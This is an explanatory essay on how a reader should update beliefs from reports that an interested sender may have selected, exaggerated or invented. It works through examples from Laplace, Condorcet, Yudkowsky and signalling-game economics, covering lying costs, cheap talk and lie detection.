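# How to update on a report that the sender may have distorted

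## Why a published report is not the evidence behind it

A published report depends both on the facts and on how someone who knows them chose what to publish, so a reader who wants the facts has to reason about that choice too. A company knows its own sales and publishes accounts, a referee knows a student and writes a letter, and a seller knows a car's faults and writes the advertisement. Economists call the informed party the sender and the reader the receiver. Since the early 1980s, they have built mathematical models of what a receiver should believe when the sender has an interest in the answer. Statisticians have a parallel literature on filtered data.

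What a receiver should conclude from a true report can depend heavily on how the sender chose what to include. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads, landing heads two thirds of the time, or towards tails, landing heads one third of the time. Someone flips it ten times out of the receiver's sight and then truthfully says that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Almost any probability that the coin favours heads can be right, depending on how the speaker picked the flips to mention.

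If the speaker chose at random which three flips to report before looking at the results, the report is as strong as evidence from three flips that the receiver watched. Each head is twice as likely from the heads-biased coin as from the tails-biased one (2/3 against 1/3), so three heads favour the heads-biased coin by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89.

A speaker who wants to promote the heads-biased coin might instead look at all ten results and, whenever there are at least three heads, report three of the heads at random. The receiver then learns only that there were at least three heads. The heads-biased coin produces that many with probability 0.997 and the tails-biased coin with probability 0.701, so the same report favours the heads-biased coin by only 1.4 to 1. If the two coins were equally likely beforehand, the heads-biased coin now has probability 0.59.

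If the speaker names every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Three heads and seven tails count 16 to 1 against the heads-biased coin (0.06). The order of search also matters. If the speaker names the first three heads, the report reveals the six tails that came before the third head, and the evidence is 8 to 1 against.

In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Zack Davis compared the 0.89 with the 0.06 and pointed out that selective reporting never misleads a receiver who knows the speaker's rule for choosing what to report. It can mislead a receiver who is wrong about that rule.

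### Bayes' rule for a published report

Some vocabulary makes the calculation general. The *state* is the fact the receiver wants to know, here the coin's bias. The *evidence* is what the sender has observed, here ten results, and the *report* is what the sender publishes. A *reporting strategy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the sender turns evidence into a report. The receiver's probabilities before and after reading are the *prior* and the *posterior*, and Bayes' rule connects them most simply in the form of odds:

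posterior odds of A against B = prior odds × P(report | A) / P(report | B)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the report is in state A than in state B. To find each of its two terms, the receiver runs through everything the sender might have seen:

P(report | A) = sum over all possible evidence of P(evidence | A) × P(sender publishes this report | evidence)

The last factor, the reporting strategy, equals 1 for one sequence of ten flips and 0 for the other 1,023 when the speaker names every head. That sequence has probability 8/59,049 under the heads-biased coin and 128/59,049 under the tails-biased one, which gives the likelihood ratio of 1 to 16.

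The receiver should condition on the fact that this sender published this report, not on the report's content alone. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The spoken sentence is not the fact itself". One of his examples is the Monty Hall problem. Money is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 to show an empty room, and the contestant may switch to door 3. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but the chance that switching wins depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, switching wins two times in three. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hold the money. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

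A *naive receiver* treats the report as if it were the whole evidence. This is correct exactly when the sender is equally likely to publish the report under every possible body of evidence consistent with it. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, and Grünwald and Halpern discuss it in *Updating Probabilities*. For example, a report of heads in places 4, 6 and 9 is consistent with 128 sequences. The speaker who draws lots has a 1 in 120 chance of issuing it under each of them, so the receiver can take it at face value. The speaker who names every head would issue it under only one of them, so the condition fails. Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition holds rather rarely, and that in some settings no reporting strategy can satisfy it.

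Yudkowsky calls a sender whose reports need this kind of care a *clever arguer*. In *The Bottom Line*, two sealed boxes are up for auction, one of which contains a diamond, and the owners bid for an advocate. Box B's owner bids more, so the advocate first writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of the page, then fills the space above with true signs that favour B, such as its blue stamp and lighter weight. The conclusion is evidence of which owner bid more. The signs are some evidence about the diamond, but the reader has to compare them with the signs the same advocate would have found for an empty box.

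In a reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky said that belief should rise with each point such an arguer makes, because each point rules out that the arguer had nothing more to offer, and fall when the arguer stops. The same happens in the coin example if the speaker who names every head does so in shuffled order. After the third head, the odds are 1.4 to 1 for the heads-biased coin. If the speaker then falls silent, they drop to 1 to 16. This doesn't justify dismissing every argument from an interested party. Someone who already knows the case for box A has no reason to suppose that B's advocate is hiding further signs in A's favour, so that person can still count the blue stamp as evidence.

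### Working out the strategy from the motive

Receivers seldom know the sender's reporting strategy, but they often know what the sender wants, and they can use game theory to infer the strategy from that motive. An *equilibrium* consists of a reporting strategy and a way of reading reports such that the sender could not gain by reporting differently, given how the receiver reads, and the receiver reads correctly, given how the sender reports.

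Suppose a speaker has seen all ten flips, cannot state a falsehood, and wants the receiver to believe the coin is biased toward heads. Taking the report at face value cannot be part of an equilibrium, because the speaker would respond by naming every head and omitting the tails, which would make the face-value reading wrong. Treating each unmentioned flip as a tail can be, because the speaker then loses by leaving out a head and so names them all, and the unmentioned flips are in fact tails. Economists call the chain of inferences that leads to this point unraveling. The right reading depends on the space available as well as the motive, since a speaker with the same motive but room for only three flips would have led the receiver to the 1.4 to 1 reading.

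A *sophisticated* receiver reasons this way, but real people often do not. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) found that some subjects corrected fully for selection, while many stated beliefs that ignored the missing items altogether. *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) reported experiments with 3,615 participants in which the sender gained if the receiver believed a state was Red. Receivers thought deception equally likely whether the sender could deceive by a direct lie, a partial truth, feigned ignorance or silence. But they followed direct lies most, apparently because a direct lie points most plainly to an action. An equilibrium therefore describes how a report *should* be read if both sides reason well. A sender who expects naive readers will behave differently, and a sophisticated receiver has to allow for that too.

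### Four kinds of distortion

An *altered report* is one that differs from what an honest sender with the same evidence would have published. How a sender can alter a report depends on the setting. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, separates models in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie from the "cheap talk" tradition, in which they can say anything without penalty. In settings between these two, senders can lie but face a penalty for it. Receivers can usefully sort distortions by what they need to know to undo them.

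To interpret silence, the receiver has to know whether the sender had any evidence to disclose. In the earlier example, the speaker names three heads when there are three and otherwise says nothing. If the speaker certainly watched the flips, silence favours the tails-biased coin by 88 to 1. If there is an even chance that the speaker was out of the room, the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1.

*Selection* means publishing true items from a larger pool because they are favourable. To allow for it, the receiver needs to know the size of the pool and how the items were chosen. Three heads from three flips favour the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1; three heads chosen from ten flips favour it by 1.4 to 1; and three chosen from twenty, by 1.02 to 1. In Davis's example, ten thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 99% of the time still yield about a hundred tails, enough for a trusted but partial reporter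 who wants people to believe that the coin favours tails. He adds that many well-meaning people under the same social pressure may leave out the same facts, in which case consulting more of them does not help much. As a partial remedy, he proposes that senders disclose how they filter what they report. Selection can occur even when nobody hides the fact that evidence exists, and *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to measure its effect separately from that of concealment.

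An *exaggerated* report rises and falls with the true value but is too high. To correct it, the receiver needs to know how much the sender gains from a higher figure and how much the sender loses, through penalties, effort or guilt, by departing from the truth. This loss is called the *lying cost*. If the gain and the lying cost lead every sender to add ten points, the receiver can subtract ten and lose no information.

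*Invention* makes the report independent of the evidence, so the receiver needs to know how often senders of this kind invent and what they write when they do. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to have drawn lots honestly or to have claimed heads for three randomly drawn flip numbers without looking at the coin. The likelihood ratio then falls from 8 to (8 + 27)/(1 + 27), or 1.25. An inventor is equally likely to issue the report in either state, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

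### Lying without deception, and deception without lying

Two of these distortions can occur without a false statement, and not every false statement leaves someone with a false belief. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines lying and deception separately. A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning rules out the state the sender believes to be true, regardless of how anyone reacts to it. A message is *deceptive* if the sender could have sent another message that would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. When there are only two possible states, beliefs are closer to the truth if they give the true state a higher probability.

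A referee can lie in a letter of recommendation without deceiving the reader. If every referee adds ten points and every reader takes ten off, a candidate worth 70 is rated 80 and the reader concludes 70. Alempaki and colleagues give an example of a true statement that deceives. A manager who knows that the board has already refused an employee's promotion tells the employee that "promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting". The board will discuss other promotions but not this one, so the employee stays on in false hope.

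Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) note in *Truth and Deception* that a true report can mislead a reader who expects bias. If the reader expects referees to add 10 points, a referee who gives 80 to a candidate worth 80 will leave the reader thinking the candidate is worth 70.

Sobel's definition of a lie requires words to have a meaning fixed outside the game. Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains why. If a speaker says "dog" while pointing to a dog four times in five and to a tree the fifth time, a learner could conclude that the word means "dog with probability 0.8", and then nobody has lied. The receiver doesn't need to settle whether the speaker lied, because the update depends only on how often the speaker says "dog" in front of each thing.

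A receiver who updates correctly can still be deceived, because correct updating only makes probabilities right on average, given how the sender behaves. Sobel describes an equilibrium in which the sender always says B in state 1 and sometimes says B in state 0. If the states are equally likely and the sender says B half the time in state 0, a rational receiver who hears B puts probability 2/3 on state 1. Over many such reports, this will match how often the state is 1. But each time the sender says B in state 0, the sender deceives the receiver, since saying A would have revealed the truth.

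### The receiver's procedure

1. *What could the sender have done?* List the reports that were open to the sender, silence included, and ask whether false ones were possible and at what cost.
2. *What did the sender want?* The motive narrows the possible reporting strategies to those worth the sender's while.
3. *How probable is this report in each state?* Sum over the evidence the sender may have had, take the ratio between states, and multiply by the prior odds.
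4. *Do the reports identify the answer?* An honest sender in one state and a distorting sender in another may produce identical reports, and more of the same reports will not tell them apart. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for receivers who do not know the sender's strategy.
5. *Can the receiver carry out the computation?* Grünwald and Halpern mention a population of 100 people, each sick or healthy, which already allows 2<sup>100</sup> possible worlds. That is too many to list, so a correct answer can exist and still take more computation than the receiver can afford.

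## Calculate whether a report is accurate or altered

To find how probable a report is in each state, a receiver who cannot tell whether the sender is honest has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose the sender is honest with probability q and otherwise *strategic*, choosing the report for its effect on the reader. The probability of seeing report m is then a mixture of what the two kinds of sender would do:

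P(m | state) = q × P(m | state, honest sender) + (1 − q) × P(m | state, strategic sender)

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a posterior for the state. The same ingredients give a second posterior, for the event that the sender altered the report:

P(altered | m) = P(sender is strategic, publishes m, and would honestly have published something else) / P(m)

An investor deciding whether to buy shares needs the first posterior, and an auditor deciding whether to open the company's books needs the second. The two can differ widely because an honest sender may be mistaken, which makes the report false but unaltered, and a strategic sender may invent something that happens to be true. The receiver may have to estimate q from the source's record, but the calculation is easier to follow with q known.

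### A witness who deceives one time in ten

In *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an urn of tickets numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone draws one, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces number 79. This could have come about in two ways:

- Number 79 came out and the witness told the truth: 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
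- Another number came out, the witness lied, and the lie happened to be 79 out of 999 possible false numbers: 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000.

The first is nine times as probable as the second, so the witness is right with probability 9/10.

Now suppose the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness reports that the white ball was drawn. The probability that the white ball was drawn and the witness told the truth is again 9/10,000. The probability that a black ball was drawn and the witness lied is 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000, because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white. Given the report, the probability that the white ball was drawn is therefore 9/1,008, or less than 1%.

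Ticket 79 and the white ball were equally improbable beforehand, and the witness lies equally often in both cases. But the witness's lies about tickets are spread over 999 numbers, so very few of them name 79, whereas the witness always says "white" when lying about a black ball. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8,991 to 1 for the ticket and only 9 to 1 for the ball.

Laplace also considers a witness who has a stake in number 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine. The probability that 79 came out then falls to 9/120. If the same motive also makes the witness certain to tell the truth when 79 does come out, the probability rises only to 10/121.

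| Report | Chance that a liar would choose it | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 79, no motive | 1/999 | 0.90 |
| Ticket 79, with a stake in it | 1/9 | 0.075 |
| White ball | 1 | 0.009 |

For the same reason, a witness who usually lies can still be informative. If there are three tickets and the witness tells the truth 40% of the time, the probability that the announced number is correct rises from 1/3 to 0.4. With two tickets, it falls from 1/2 to 0.4.

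The Marquis de Condorcet had taken up the same puzzle in 1784. People readily believe a trustworthy man who says that ticket 256 won a lottery of 100,000 tickets, but they would be slower to believe him if he said that a woman had given birth to twelve children at once. In *Suite du mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, Condorcet proposed comparing the probability of the reported event with the average probability of the other events the witness might have reported. The two are equal for the lottery ticket, so the report is as credible as the witness. His method gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for a liar who picks at random among the false reports.

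Condorcet applied the method to the seven kings of Rome, whose reigns lasted 257 years according to ancient historians. Voltaire had used the improbability of such long reigns to cast doubt on the history. Condorcet put the probability of exactly 257 years at about 0.0008, but any other exact total would also have been improbable. He compared it with the 413 other possible totals and got a figure of about 1/4. At that figure, believing the total requires somewhat better historians than believing an ordinary fact would, but there is no reason to reject the historians' account.

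### False reports that nobody altered

A witness can also be wrong in good faith. In *De la probabilité des témoignages*, Laplace uses p for the probability that the witness does not want to deceive and r for the probability that the witness is not mistaken, and works through the four combinations. In one of these, the witness is both mistaken and deceitful, and may tell the truth by accident.

The two posteriors now come apart. Let p and r both be 0.9, and let the witness announce the white ball. Multiplying each combination by 1,000 for convenience gives these weights:

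- honest and correct: 0.81
- honest but mistaken: 89.91
- deceitful and correct about the colour: 89.91
- deceitful and mistaken, and so accidentally right: 0.01

The announcement is false with probability 0.995, but the witness altered it with probability only 0.50. A receiver who concluded that the witness lied because the announcement is almost certainly false would wrongly accuse half of these witnesses.

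### Why one rate of truthfulness is not enough

These calculations assume that each witness tells the truth at a single rate. Jules Bienaymé objected in 1838 that a person may tell the truth at one rate when an event has happened and at another when it has not. He was criticizing a formula by Laplace for the reliability of jury verdicts, which speakers had cited in the French parliament three years earlier. In *Probabilité des jugements et des témoignages*, he pointed out that jurors take special care before voting to convict and run little risk in voting to acquit, so their chance of error depends on whether the accused is guilty.

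The correction can be large. Suppose the witness reports a white ball truthfully nine times in ten but, on seeing a black one, claims it was white only once in a thousand. The probability that the white ball came out is then 0.47 instead of 0.009. The credibility of an improbable report depends most on how often the witness makes that report falsely, which is hard to infer from an overall record of truthfulness.

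A second objection is that the report itself is evidence about the witness. Lydia McGrew argues in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* that the improbability of a story reasonably affects the running estimate of the teller's reliability. Whether it should here depends on what "one time in ten" means. If every witness lies a tenth of the time, independently on each occasion, an announcement of the white ball has no bearing on whether that witness's next statement is true. If instead nine witnesses in ten never lie and the tenth always does, an announcement of ticket 79 leaves the probability that the witness is a liar at 0.1, but an announcement of the white ball raises it to 0.99, and the receiver should disbelieve whatever that witness says next.

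### A sender who always says "good"

A mixture of sender types can accommodate both objections. Let a company's prospects be good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. Half of senders report the truth, and the other half say "good" whatever they know. Senders as a group are then truthful every time in the good state and half the time in the bad one, as Bienaymé's point allows. The four possibilities are:

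| State | Honest sender | Strategic sender |
|---|---|---|
| Good | says "good" (0.15) | says "good" (0.15) |
| Bad | says "bad" (0.35) | says "good" (0.35) |

A "good" report has a total probability of 0.65. Good states account for 0.30 of that, so the posterior probability of a good state is 0.30/0.65 = 0.46. Altered reports account for the other 0.35, so the probability that the report was altered is 0.35/0.65 = 0.54. Only honest senders in the bad state send a "bad" report, so the receiver can believe it completely.

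These two posteriors add up to 1 because every sender in this example knows the state, so a report is false exactly when the sender has altered it. The probability that the sender is *strategic* rises from 0.5 to 0.50/0.65 = 0.77. This is higher than the 0.54 probability that the report was altered, because some strategic senders have good news and no need to alter it. The 0.77 becomes the prior probability that the sender is strategic when evaluating their next report.

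### Deriving the lying rate from incentives

The example assumed that half of senders would lie in the bad state. A receiver who knows what senders gain and lose by lying can calculate this rate. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, gives the sender a payoff of 1 when the receiver takes the action the sender wants, and subtracts a lying cost whenever the message is false. Only the sender knows the size of that cost.

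In a simple version for a single report, let the lying cost be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let the sender's gain from saying "good" equal the receiver's belief that the state is good. Call that belief b. Saying "bad" earns nothing, since the receiver then knows the state. In the bad state, a sender lies if the lying cost is below b, and a fraction b of senders have costs that low. The lying rate therefore equals the belief. The belief in turn depends on the lying rate through Bayes' rule:

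b = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × lying rate) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7b)

This rearranges to 0.7b² + 0.3b − 0.3 = 0, whose positive solution is b = 0.47. In equilibrium, 47% of senders lie when the state is bad, and the state has a 47% chance of being good after a "good" report.

No other level of trust would be stable. If receivers believed every "good" report, every sender in the bad state would lie, and the probability that the state is good given a "good" report would be only 0.3. If receivers then lowered their trust to 0.3, only 30% of senders in the bad state would find lying worthwhile, and the probability would rise to 0.59. Repeating these steps gives values that alternate above and below 0.47, moving closer to it each time.

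More trust therefore leads to more lying, even when receivers have good reason to trust. If the prior probability of a good state doubles to 0.6, the lying rate rises to 69%, because senders have more reason to fake a more believable claim. The correct posterior is then 0.69. A receiver who assumed that 47% of senders would still lie would put it at 0.76.

Pei finds a related effect when a patient sender reports repeatedly to receivers who can check past reports. Suppose again that the good state has probability 0.3, and that each receiver acts only if they think the good state is more likely than not. If receivers know the sender's lying cost, the sender can earn at most 0.3 per report on average, the same as by always telling the truth. If the lying cost is zero but receivers think it might be close to 1, the maximum rises to nearly 0.6, because the sender benefits from being mistaken for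 someone more reluctant to lie.

These lying rates assume that senders know which messages persuade. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, asked people to record true and false video messages about news events. The senders overestimated how believable their true messages were. Most senders who were asked to persuade told the truth even when they had an incentive to lie, while most of the others lied when they had that incentive. A receiver who calculates the lying rate from payoffs alone may therefore be too suspicious of an inexperienced sender.

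### Adding a lie detector

Sometimes the receiver has a second clue, such as a fact-checker's warning or a nervous voice. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) treats this clue as a detector that is more likely to sound an alarm when the message is false than when it is true. The receiver updates first on the message, then on whether the alarm sounded.

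In the example where half of senders lie, a "good" report left odds of 6 to 7 for the good state. If the detector raises an alarm for 90% of false messages and 30% of true ones, an alarm multiplies these odds by 0.3/0.9, which lowers the probability of a good state to 0.22. No alarm multiplies them by 0.7/0.1, which raises the probability to 0.86. If there are no honest senders and the strategic sender says "good" in both states, the report doesn't change the odds, and the receiver can learn only from the detector.

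However, a sender who knows about the detector may change strategy, so the first update has to use the new lying rate. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, show that this rate can go up. Their sender commits in advance to a rate of lying, faces no penalty for lying, and knows that the detector catches some lies but never flags a true statement. Suppose the good state has a prior probability of 0.3, and the receiver acts whenever its updated probability is at least 1/2. Without a detector, the sender does best by lying in 3/7 of bad states, which makes a "good" report just believable enough for the receiver to act. If the detector catches a quarter of lies, the sender lies in 4/7 of bad states. Three quarters of those lies get through, the same number as before, so neither side is better or worse off. Better detection helps this receiver only once the detector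 catches more than 4/7 of lies, because the sender is then already lying in every bad state and can't lie more often to compensate.

In the lying-cost model, the sender responds in the opposite way. Each sender weighs a personal cost of lying against the chance of being believed, so a detector that catches half of lies makes lying less worthwhile. The lying rate falls from 0.47 to 0.35, and the receiver should assign a probability of 0.71 that a "good" report is true if it passes the detector. The receiver therefore needs to know whether the sender limits lying to keep the message credible or because lying is costly.

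The effect of lie detection also depends on other details of the setting. Pawlick and colleagues find that when senders always want the receiver to guess wrong, detectors tuned to catch most lies encourage more honesty than detectors tuned to avoid false alarms. In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) finds that when the two sides' interests partly agree, even a detector that catches fewer than half of lies can allow the sender to reveal everything. But Min and Ederer also find that a better detector can harm the receiver if the sender's commitment is only partly binding.

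### A sender who knows nothing

Some senders have no evidence. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) adds such a sender to a standard model of communication and considers the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's claim that people who are indifferent to the truth do more damage than liars.

A sender who knows nothing but still says "good" is a third type in the mixture formula. In the company example, suppose half of senders are honest, 30% know the state and always say "good", and the other 20% know nothing and always say "good". The posterior for a good state is still 0.46, since the ignorant senders behave like the strategic ones. But an honest person without evidence would have said so, so every "good" from an ignorant sender is an altered report, even when the state is good. The probability of alteration therefore rises from 0.54 to 0.63. The two posteriors now add to more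 than 1, because 9% of "good" reports are both altered and true.

If the ignorant senders choose between "good" and "bad" by tossing a coin, a "bad" report is no longer conclusive and leaves a 7% chance that the state is good. The receiver therefore has to consider what an ignorant sender would want to say.

Srivastava and colleagues show that ignorant senders can harm or help the receiver, depending on whether they want the estimate to be high or low. In their model the state is a number between 0 and 1, and an informed sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount. This sender says "bottom" for states below some threshold and "top" for the rest. With a bias of 0.2 the threshold is 0.1, so the sender says "top" nine times in ten and the receiver learns little. If one sender in ten is ignorant and wants high estimates, the ignorant senders always say "top", which makes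 the informed senders' messages even less informative. If they want low estimates, they always say "bottom". Because "bottom" then lowers the receiver's estimate less, informed senders use it for any state up to 0.23, and the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.061 to 0.054. This benefit depends on the bias being large. With a bias of 0.1, the same ignorant senders raise the error from 0.031 to 0.038.

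### An official report that someone may have overridden

So far, the honest part of the mixture has been a truthful report. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), the sender designs that part too. A country's leader wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The leader announces how the report will depend on the economy, but the report follows that method only with some probability, called the bank's credibility. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses the message. The mixture formula applies here with credibility in place of q.

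The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, counted as 2, if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4. It makes a small investment, counted as 1, if that probability is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and it invests nothing if the probability is below 1/4.

With full credibility, the leader chooses a blurred report that is "good" in 3/4 of good economies and 1/4 of bad ones. The firm then puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 after a "good" report, just enough for a large investment, and at 1/4 after a "bad" one, just enough for a small investment. Average investment is 3/2, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, no more than it would have earned with no report.

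If credibility falls to 2/3 and the leader keeps the blurred report, always writing "good" when interfering, a "good" report would raise the firm's belief that the economy is good to only 0.625, too low for a large investment. The leader does better to commission a fully accurate report. "Good" then appears in every good economy and, through interference, in a third of bad ones, so the firm's belief after a "good" report returns to 3/4. Average investment is 4/3, and the firm's expected profit *rises* to 1/3. Half of all "good" reports now come from the leader's interference, but only a quarter of all "good" reports are altered, because in a good economy the bank would have reported "good" anyway.

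If credibility falls further, even a fully accurate method cannot raise the belief to 3/4. The leader can then get, at best, the small investment that the firm would have made anyway. A receiver who learns that an institution has become less independent should also check whether its official method has changed, because a more informative method may make up for the interference.

### Whether people adjust for incentives

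All of these calculations require the receiver to respond to what the sender stands to gain. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) tested whether people do this, using 750 American social media users. Senders learned the correct answer to a factual question and then chose a true or a false message. The questions were often politically charged, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas commit more violent crime than citizens. Receivers rated the probability that the message was true. Some senders earned more if the receiver rated them as truthful and others did not, and the experimenter told receivers which kind they faced.

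Paying senders to seem truthful made them send false messages 7.3 percentage points more often, an increase of about a third, mainly when the false answer suited the receiver's political party. Receivers had all played the sender's part in a practice round, but they did not rate paid senders lower. The ratings were 0.3 points higher, with a standard error of 1.2 points. When the truth went against the receiver's party, payment made senders 10.7 points less truthful, but ratings fell by only 1.1 points.

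The receivers used some of what they knew about the sender, since they gave higher ratings to senders from their own party. Receivers might do better if the sender's motive were more obvious. Paying senders for being believed rewards them for telling people what they want to hear, but receivers may not see this at first because the payment sounds like a reason to be honest.

When some receivers fail to adjust, the others have to adjust more. Suppose half the receivers in the lying-cost example believed every "good" report, and senders could not tell which kind of receiver they faced. The lying rate in the bad state would rise from 0.47 to 0.69, and a sophisticated receiver should then put the probability of a good state at 0.38 after a "good" report.

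## Correct a reported figure for exaggeration

A company that can say only "good" or "bad" either tells the truth or lies, but a report that contains a number can be false by a little or a lot. How far a sender exaggerates depends on what each extra point gains and costs. Suppose the sender gains one unit for every unit by which the receiver's estimate rises, and pays a lying cost that grows with the square of the exaggeration:

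sender's payoff = receiver's estimate − (c/2) × (report − truth)²

The number c measures how heavily lying costs weigh on the sender. Suppose also that receivers allow for exaggeration by subtracting some fixed amount from every report. Adding one more unit to the report then raises their estimate by one unit, which is worth 1 to the sender. That extra unit costs c × (report − truth), which is close to nothing at first and rises steadily as the exaggeration grows. The sender stops where the gain equals the cost:

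1 = c × (report − truth), so report = truth + 1/c

A sophisticated receiver who knows c subtracts 1/c from the report and recovers the truth exactly. A naive receiver believes the report and overestimates the truth by 1/c.

The referees who add ten points to every letter fit this formula with c = 0.1. If they had half as much to lose from lying (c = 0.05), they would add twenty points, and a reader who still subtracted ten would rate every candidate ten points too high.

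### Why senders pay for an exaggeration that fools nobody

Adding ten points gives each referee a lying cost of (0.1/2) × 10² = 5 units, and sophisticated readers take the ten points off again. But readers would take ten points off an honest letter too, so a referee who told the truth would save 5 units of lying cost and lose 10 units of belief. Exaggerating by twenty points instead of ten would gain 10 units of belief but raise the lying cost from 5 to 20. Ten points is therefore the referee's best choice, even though all referees would be better off if they could jointly commit to telling the truth. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* compares this waste to the waste in a well-known model of education in which workers study only to prove their ability.

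The amount to subtract can vary from report to report. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses a case where the truth cannot fall below zero and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to exceed the truth by a set amount, rather than to be as high as possible. The sender with the worst possible news does not exaggerate, since receivers cannot think any worse of that sender. Senders with slightly better news exaggerate a little to set themselves apart, and the exaggeration grows towards a ceiling as the news improves. If the ceiling is 10, a true value of 1.9 produces a report of 6.9, a true value of 14 produces 23, and a true value of 36 produces about 46. The receiver can still recover the truth by subtracting 5 from the lowest of these reports and almost 10 from the highest.

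Kartik and colleagues show that gullible receivers can limit exaggeration even when lying itself carries no penalty. Suppose the sender wants the estimate to be 10 points above the truth, and the receiver is naive with probability 1/2. In equilibrium the sender adds 20 points. A sophisticated receiver subtracts all 20 and ends up 10 points below what the sender wants, while a naive one ends up 10 points above it. Any further exaggeration would lose the sender as much with the naive receiver as it gained with the sophisticated one.

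In general, the sender adds the desired excess divided by the probability that the receiver is naive. If the desired excess is 10 points and only one receiver in ten is naive, the sender adds 100 points, so the few naive receivers fare much worse than they would if more receivers were naive. A sophisticated receiver therefore has to consider who else the sender thinks is reading. A sender who mistakenly believes that the receiver might be naive exaggerates in the same way. Kartik and colleagues see this as a reason for rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business, because naive investors, unlike sophisticated ones, cannot decode an inflated recommendation.

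### When the scale has a top

These results hold only if the sender can always report a higher figure. Letters of recommendation often have a highest possible rating, so a writer cannot exaggerate for a candidate who deserves it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that when the scale has a maximum, senders cannot reveal everything, however large the lying cost. Full revelation would require each sender to claim more than senders with slightly worse news, but the scale ends before all of them can.

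Take a scale from 0 to 100 on which all true values are equally likely. The referee wants the reader's estimate to be 25 points too high, and dislikes a given exaggeration in the letter as much as an equally large miss in the reader's estimate. Solving Kartik's equations for this case gives the following pattern:

- Candidates worth up to 66 receive inflated scores that are all different, the highest of them about 90. The reader can work back from each score to the true value.
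- Candidates worth more than 66 all receive 100. The reader can conclude only that the candidate is somewhere between 66 and 100, with an average of 83.
- Nobody receives a score between 90 and 100. Moving up to 100 makes the reader's estimate jump from 66 to 83, and only a jump in the lying cost keeps weaker candidates' referees from making the same move.

The best estimate for a candidate with a score of 100 is the average of everyone who would receive that score. Subtracting the usual 25 points would give 75, which is too low. If referees were four times as averse to lying as in the example, they would add at most about 6 points, and only candidates above 90 would share the top score. If they were instead a quarter as averse and wanted the estimate to be 50 points too high, every candidate would receive 100 and the reader would learn nothing from the letters.

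### When words cost nothing

If the sender loses nothing by lying, the report is cheap talk, and receivers have no fixed exaggeration to subtract. A sender who wants the highest possible estimate would send whichever message produced it, whatever the truth, so receivers would learn nothing. A sender who wants the estimate to be only somewhat too high can convey some information, but not an exact figure. If receivers took each number to stand for a different true value, the sender would pick a number that stood for a value higher than the true one.

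*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the sender then reports, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem was right.

Suppose the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 10 points too high on the 100-point scale. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and the receiver estimates 15 after the first and 65 after the second. If the true value is exactly 30, the sender wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both estimates, so either message is equally good. At any other value, the sender prefers the true message. A boundary at 50 would not work because the estimates would be 25 and 75, and a sender with a true value of 45, who wants an estimate of 55, would claim to be above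 50.

The intervals always widen towards the end of the scale that the sender favours. If the desired excess is 2 points, the sender can convey five categories, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64, so a report of the lowest category is much more precise than a report of the highest. If the desired excess is 25 points or more, there is no informative equilibrium.

A receiver facing cheap talk may do better to let the sender decide. In the example with a 10-point excess, the receiver's average squared error is 308 with the two-message report but only 100 if the sender decides, because the sender always chooses 10 points too high. Lying costs can make interpreting the report the better option. If they weigh a quarter as much as the sender's concern for the receiver's estimate, Kartik's model has an equilibrium in which the squared error from interpreting the report falls to 45, even though every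 sender whose true figure is above 62 claims 100.

### When the receiver does not know the motive

So far we have assumed that the receiver knows how much the sender gains from a higher estimate. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price has more to gain than one who plans to stay for a decade, and investors may not know which kind of manager wrote the accounts. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) summarizes a model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors cannot fully correct for the bias because they do not know the manager's objective.

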